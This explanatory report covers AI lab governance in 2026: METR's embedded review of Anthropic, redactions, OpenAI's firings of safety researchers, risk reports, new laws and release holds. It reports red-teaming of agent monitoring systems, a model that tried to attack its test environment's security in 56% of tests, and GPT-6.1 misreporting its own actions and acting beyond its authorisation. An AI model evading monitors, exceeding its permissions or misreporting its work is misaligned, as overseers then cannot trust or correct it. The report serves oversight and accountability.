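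The disagreement over the August report was narrower. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but not about how far the models were from the threshold. Anthropic had described the acceleration as less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that roughly a factor of two would have been more informative to the public, given the figure of 1.97. Anthropic's wording may have been literally true, but it made the company seem further from its own threshold than it was, which only a reviewer with the private version could have noticed.

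METR has also tested companies' defences directly. In early 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Such exercises probably do more immediate good than an opinion about a risk report, since they give the developer specific flaws to fix. A repeat test would show whether the developer had fixed them.

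### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

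According to Brinsa, Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Proposals to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research depend on independent checks of this kind.

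Anthropic expanded the arrangement while the study was under way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, so it would let outsiders see that information and report their conclusions.

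EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR employees' risk analysis, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

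Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat, because another team can't easily redo an interview or get the same internal data.

### The redacted assessment

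METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

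McCandlish, who is now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up AI research. This defense has some merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing ways to achieve it could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which reason was decisive for any given redaction.

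Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. The published benchmark analysis gave a similar central estimate of 1.9, so the secret evidence doesn't seem to have changed METR's estimate much. A reader who distrusts METR's judgement can therefore still find some support for its main estimate in the published analysis, although Anthropic supplied much of the data.

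It is much harder to check why progress accelerated and whether the acceleration will continue. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but was very unsure. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's threshold depends on both questions, and the redacted details of bottlenecks and forecasts would be directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

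METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views. Cotra accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust them on difficult scientific questions.

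Cotra gives three reasons for companies to publish their evidence. Competing companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Scientists outside the companies have less to gain from going fast, but they can't help set standards without the evidence. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

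Cotra also doubts that evaluators should focus on verifying companies' claims, since most are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather evaluators investigate the important questions for themselves. The METR assessment did this but fell well short of her standard of transparency, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions, although METR had accepted the terms.

METR was probably still right to agree to such terms, because its conclusions were useful even without the evidence, and if it had refused, the public would have had only Anthropic's account. But a government could obtain more. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the full report and whatever else it knows. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would also help, because it could check METR's judgement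 without publishing anybody's secrets.

### How independent METR is

In September 2026, SE Gyges published an essay called *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The question matters because a blind spot at METR could affect several checks that look separate. METR has tested Anthropic's models, red-teamed its monitoring, reviewed its risk reports and placed staff in its offices.

METR is funded by donations, so money is not the most obvious problem. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, but Anthropic did provide free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Other developers have also given it tokens and access.

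Access is a bigger problem, because METR can't do this work unless developers let it in. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even without a threat, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording and let some disagreements go.

Developers and evaluators also hire from the same small group of people. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Anthropic's rules for reviewers cover financial interests and close personal relationships but don't mention job negotiations. The rules should cover these too, because a reviewer hoping for a job may be more reluctant to offend the developer than one who owns a few of its shares.

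METR's record is the best evidence in its favour. It publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, and Anthropic gave it more access that autumn. In November it disclosed the redactions, the dropped check and the job offer, none of which made the arrangement look better. But the public can't see any criticisms that METR decided not to make. Its staff may also lean towards alarm, because many people who work on these risks already think the risks are serious. In this case, though, Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found.

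*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement from METR, says the organization never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has since taken on work that looks a lot like auditing, but it still can't demand documents or block a release. It seems able to correct Anthropic's public statements, but there is much less evidence that it can change what Anthropic does when the change would require a large sacrifice.

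More evaluators would reduce the dependence on METR. Anthropic argues that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing risk reports. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create some by committing to work with them. The new evaluators will need scrutiny too. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Accenture, for example, has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, which gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms.

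### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to speak frankly to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

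The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company has to be able to punish people who mishandle secrets, and an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't. But the public hasn't seen what the researchers shared or which rules they broke, so it can't judge whether dismissing them was justified.

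Even if OpenAI acted properly, employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator, will probably say less. A developer can reduce this risk by putting in writing what staff may discuss with evaluators and whom to ask when unsure. It could also let evaluators interview staff without a manager present. If a dispute still arises, someone other than the managers whose work is under review should investigate it.

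### How to judge a review

A favourable review is more reassuring when the reviewers are more likely to find a serious problem and be able to report it. Suppose one risk assessment in five contains a serious error. If reviewers find and publish half of these errors, an assessment that passes review still has an 11% chance of containing one (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If they find and publish 90%, the chance is about 2%. If they find and publish only 10%, it is 18%, only slightly below the 20% chance before review.

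Anyone who reads or commissions a review can estimate how thorough it was by asking:

- **Which version did they test?** A result for an early snapshot may not apply to the released model. If the developer made changes in response to a finding, the same reviewers should repeat the test.
- **How long did they have, and when did they finish?** A few days may be enough for a set of automated tests but not for a long investigation. A review that ends after the launch can influence only later decisions.
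- **What could they see?** It helps to know whether they had a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, internal documents and private conversations with staff. The report should also list any requests that the developer refused.
- **What could they publish?** The reviewers should be able to reveal that redactions exist and whether their conclusions depend on the missing material. Ideally they can also say whether they agree with the reasons for them.
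- **Who paid, and what else do they want from the developer?** Free computing, future access, consulting contracts and job offers can all matter, even when no fee changes hands.
- **Can they stop the release?** If they can't, the developer should at least have to answer a serious objection in writing before it launches the model.

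## Who makes the decision and what must be put on record

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company leaders decide whether to release a model, though outside reviewers can object. Staff write an assessment and someone more senior approves it. The companies differ in who gives that approval, who can reverse the decision, and how much of the reasoning outsiders can read.

### Who decides at each company

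At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a Risk Report and any training or release plans that follow from it. When a new model comes out between Risk Reports, the officer alone makes the final decision on how it changes the latest assessment, according to the Mythos 5 system card.

The officer also approves other decisions about training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets ambiguous rules, and receives complaints that colleagues have broken the rules. These duties give one person a lot of discretion. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who have both held the post, co-founded Anthropic and presumably have large financial stakes in its success.

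The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the models' low added risk. The board could still reverse a decision, since the chief executive answers to it, and the Trust has influence because it elects directors. But withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder than delaying its release, so a check that comes afterwards is weaker.

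OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release, even one the framework would allow. On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, but it works only if the committee learns of a problem before the launch.

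Google DeepMind is the least specific about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, its response to a dangerous capability needed approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell which council would decide about a particular model, or who could overrule it.

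### How staff can object

Employees often know about a problem before the board does. Anthropic lists three ways for them to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

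Anthropic staff can take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who complained, and update the board every quarter on all complaints. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

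Until July 2026, Anthropic required itself to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic was growing quickly and reasonably wanted to restrict its most sensitive information. But it also relies on employees to notice when the public version is misleading, and fewer of them can now check it against the unredacted report.

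Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This matters most when internal channels fail, since an employee who has already complained to the officer and the board may have no option left but to speak publicly.

OpenAI employees can report possible violations under a general policy on raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. But some may be reluctant to use these rights after the dismissals of October 2026.

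### What a Risk Report must contain

A system card covers one new model, whereas a Risk Report covers the danger from all of a company's important models together, with its safeguards taken into account. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to include:

- The threats that Anthropic considered and how it chose them.
- For each model, the results of capability and behaviour tests, the safeguards in place, and how well those safeguards work.
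- The risk that remains from each threat, whether the models have crossed a threshold, and whether Anthropic meets the standard it recommends for the industry.
- An overall assessment of the risk, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it.
- Plans for monitoring and reducing the risk.
- Any important changes to the safeguards since the last report, and any safety goals that Anthropic missed.
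- A second look at decisions to use new models internally that no earlier report covered, including whether they still seem reasonable.

The last two items are unusual because they require Anthropic to check its earlier claims. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it has to keep the safeguard in place or track and report the change.

A report must cover every model that was publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement.

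Anthropic can redact a report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason.

Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, so the full analysis of a decision can appear long after the decision. If Anthropic started using a model internally the day after one report's cut-off date, the next report might not appear for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is a big enough step up in risk. It published one, the *Alignment Risk Update*, for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

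In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. It thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The release depended on the system card's conclusion, but Anthropic left a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to its next Risk Report, published two months later on 14 August.

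### The August 2026 Risk Report

The 186-page August report covers the period up to 15 July. It revealed that Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff already used it heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. A system card would not have covered Model 2, because Anthropic had no plans to release it.

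Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely internally, and started with a limited rollout in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than the one before a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among the people in charge and relied mainly on evidence from older snapshots. He suggested that if internal use is the biggest danger, the main review should take place before internal use begins.

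The report also described several failures. Anthropic had accidentally let the reward system see the model's written reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic also found that it had trained models on transcripts of deceptive AI from one of its own experiments, a mistake it had made before with Claude Opus 4. It suspected that every production model with training data from after December 2024 was affected.

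In another failure, for eleven months from May 2025, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and the contractors who rate them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the classifiers and the logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people could use the models without these classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases too poorly to keep out even an amateur attacker.

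Anthropic gave enough detail about its investigation for outsiders to check the reasoning. A model searched all the contractors' messages and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and the other 62 needed a closer look. Staff read all 62, plus 30 conversations from the exercises, and found no clear misuse.

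Reading 30 of 378 conversations can't show that the rest were harmless. Even if all 30 were fine, up to about 34 of the 378 could have been real misuse, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker for this kind of testing, so an attacker would have been hardest to spot in these conversations. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size.

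Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms, so the company raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It also warned that there were probably other problems it didn't know about.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes reviewing a draft of the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review found the section it covered largely faithful, but more reassuring in one place than the evidence supported. It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but did not revise the report in response. A model made by the same company is hardly an independent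 reviewer, but its review gave readers information about the redactions that they couldn't have found themselves.

### Weighing risk against benefit

The report's estimate of the danger from novel biological weapons shows why numbers are useful. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic put the chance that a given potential attacker would try to build such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. The overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten potential attackers.

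Mowshowitz thought several of these figures were too low, especially the chance of accidental release. Because the steps are separate, a reader who agrees with him can change one figure and see how the result changes. For example, doubling the chance of use raises the top of the range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25.

The top of Anthropic's range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so a 0.2% chance would mean tens of billions a year. It also estimates that novel weapons could be at least ten times as destructive as COVID-19, which would raise the figure to hundreds of billions. Only some of this danger would come from Anthropic's models, and a release decision depends on how much they add.

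Anthropic's case for the benefits is much less precise. Anthropic cites its limited release of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses, its support for safety laws, its alignment research, and the information it publishes about risks. It concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz saw some merit in these claims, but pointed out that Anthropic can't be objective about them.

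Most of these are benefits of having Anthropic among the leading AI companies, not of releasing a particular model, so they could justify almost any release that kept the company competitive. It would be more useful to compare the benefits of releasing this model now, with these safeguards, to those of waiting three months or offering it only to vetted users.

### What the law adds

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Three American states and the European Union have now made parts of the process compulsory:

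| Law | What companies must disclose | What they must assess | Whether an authority can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Catastrophic risks, following the company's own framework | No, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
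| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | No, but fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The same, with annual independent audits from 2028 | It doesn't require approval before release |
| The EU AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Technical documentation for regulators, and serious incidents | Systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, which companies must also reduce | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

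SB 53's main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers can write their own frameworks, but they must follow them and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must publish the report on a new model by the time they release it, so publishing a system card late can now break the law. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

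SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more broadly than Anthropic does. Its definition covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including some cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic therefore keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. A model could be well below every threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy and still pose a risk that Anthropic must legally assess.

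California also gives some legal protection to employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Previously, they had only their employer's promise of protection. Large developers must provide these employees with an anonymous internal reporting channel.

New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold, so publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

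Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits achieve will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's decisions were right, so a company could pass one like it after carefully documenting a bad decision.

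The EU's law is the most demanding. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code requires a framework with criteria for acceptable risk and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time of release. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

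The Commission does not approve models before release, but it can evaluate them, demand changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That fine is a much more serious threat than an American state's.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the main ideas of the three state laws into a single federal law that would override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The proposal would also give CAISI a stronger role. One national standard would be simpler for developers, but states could no longer set stricter rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

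### Federal testing and the White House accord

The US government has no general system for licensing AI models, but it has used export controls to restrict access to two. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

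The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The episode shows that officials can stop a release without a law written for that purpose. But they should have to put their reasons on record, especially when they overrule a company that has published hundreds of pages of its own reasoning.

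Federal testing before release is voluntary. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Developers may give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

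On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for these voluntary reviews. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would publish the document. After officials briefed some companies, it was still unclear how long a review would take, who would see the models, and what the government hoped to learn, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In a 9 September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies asked for the framework to be made public.

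The procedure can be public even though some test results have to stay secret. Publishing the time limits, the reviewers' roles and what happens after a bad result would help companies prepare and let the public check whether officials had followed the rules.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

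Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it morally binding and notes that Congress could still write it into law. Basu (2026) was less impressed and summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

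Anthropic had internal controls, outside reviewers and a board that receives its Risk Reports, so the accord probably changes less there than at companies with weaker procedures. It could still be useful if Congress or a regulator later specifies what the auditors must check and what happens when a company fails an audit. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would go further and let the government block risky training.

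### What a good record lets an outsider check

A good decision record identifies the model version tested, reports the test results, and explains how those results led to a conclusion about danger and then to the safeguards and the decision. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step that seems wrong. The record should also state what evidence would have changed the decision.

Anthropic finished its pilot risk report on sabotage in October 2025, five months after it released Claude Opus 4, one of the models covered. The delay is understandable for a voluntary first attempt, but the report came too late to inform that release. A report that appears months after a launch may still explain the decision honestly, but whoever writes it already knows that nothing terrible has happened.

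Readers should also check which version of the model the testers used. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests for existing biological weapons on an earlier version without safety training. It expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but did not directly compare the two. Anthropic disclosed this, but running a few harmless tasks on both versions would have given readers some evidence of whether the results carried over.

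Missing pass marks are a worse sign, because the developer can then fit its conclusion to whatever score the model gets. Overall risk ratings have the same problem. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, and would have been inclined to choose "medium" in August. Without definitions, he and Anthropic could agree on all the facts and still give different ratings.

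Outsiders can't reproduce some results even when the developer reports them clearly. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on private test methods, large amounts of computing power or settings the public can't use. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with others and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Developers could give a few outside laboratories the same tools so that they can check more of the results.

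Finally, a record should name the person who accepted the risk and describe any serious disagreement. Readers can't tell from "the company concluded" whether the safety staff agreed or an executive overruled them. In August, readers learned from Claude's review that Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Their arguments would have given readers a better sense of how uncertain the rating was than the word "low" did.

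## Delaying, limiting or cancelling a release

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they had already trained, and both slowed the training of future models. These steps reduce different risks, though press coverage has often described them all as pausing a release. Delaying a launch keeps a model away from criminals for a while. Limiting a model's use inside the company makes it less likely to do damage there. Starting the next training run later gives the company more time before it has a more dangerous model, but does nothing about the current one.

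### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's written thresholds did not require this restriction, because none of them covers cyberattacks and the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model was low.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on its hacking abilities. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the launch. Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the export-control order of 12 June.

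Anthropic gave up about two months of sales to the general public by holding back Mythos Preview, and had that time to build safeguards. If the government was right to worry about those safeguards, two months was not long enough to make them adequate.

### OpenAI slows work on Astra

OpenAI started slowing down before it announced anything about the abilities of its Astra model. After the Hugging Face incident that summer, it deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case what could safely resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that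 score well.)

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It said it was pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and planned to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

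A White House official said to Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of hacking.

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. The pause can look like a result of the Critical finding instead, partly because OpenAI discussed both in its post of 18 August. The written threshold led to the stricter rules for Astra, but OpenAI would probably have interrupted its training that summer even without one.

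After the two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale training under tighter controls and kept some larger runs on hold. On 18 August, many other Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because stopping safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the pause. The company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

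OpenAI's framework had suggested halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards for one. Instead, OpenAI introduced new controls in August and halted only the work that did not meet them. OpenAI could reply that it had safeguards by then, and that it had only not ruled out that Astra had reached the threshold. But the large run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it only four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, when it must already have had most of the evidence.

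### How OpenAI cleared Astra for release

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included information about the flaws in that test. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and found two unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, Astra built working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system.

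This was a better outcome than with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released without determining whether it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI settled that question before launch and published the answer, even though it was bad for its product.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards made severe harm sufficiently unlikely, whether from malicious users or from the model acting without permission. To assess misuse, it tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

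That is a large improvement but far from sufficient on its own. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other barriers. Classifiers screen for harmful hacking, Astra refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and OpenAI monitors those users' activity across conversations for signs of an attack.

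OpenAI tested Astra's conduct by giving it very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where it could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Astra never tried this, even with the usual safeguards off, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 56% of tests. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

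These results support the release, but like other behaviour tests, they may not show how the model behaves in real use. OpenAI had trained Astra with a particular focus on respecting restrictions, and the model may have recognised the tests. The public product also has monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. These seem necessary, though OpenAI acknowledges that they can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

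OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. The company had not published a launch date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this time was delay. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said at a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

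OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. According to Axios, people using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may get a chance to review a flagged action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

### GPT-6.1 is cancelled and GPT-6.2 ships

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 had misreported its own actions and had acted beyond its authorisation.

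Those faults are worse in combination because people who use an agent often rely on its own summary to check whether it overstepped, and an inaccurate summary can hide that it did. The faults would be especially dangerous in a model with hacking abilities like Astra's.

The problem was what the model tended to do, so a capability threshold could not have produced this decision. OpenAI had raised its alignment standards over the summer, and its September post mentions strengthened "alignment training and thresholds". But neither that post nor the one of 18 August gives a number. Outsiders therefore know that GPT-6.1 fell short of a standard, but not what the standard was or how far short the model fell.

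OpenAI was probably right to cancel the model. It gave up only an improvement to a product it was already selling, since customers could keep using the Astra it had released 25 days earlier. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model with the same faults were its only way to compete with a stronger rival.

The case also shows that clearing one version for release is little evidence that the next is safe. OpenAI had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date", and its successor failed less than a month later. A developer that treats a new version as a minor update and reuses most of the old safety argument could easily miss a change like this.

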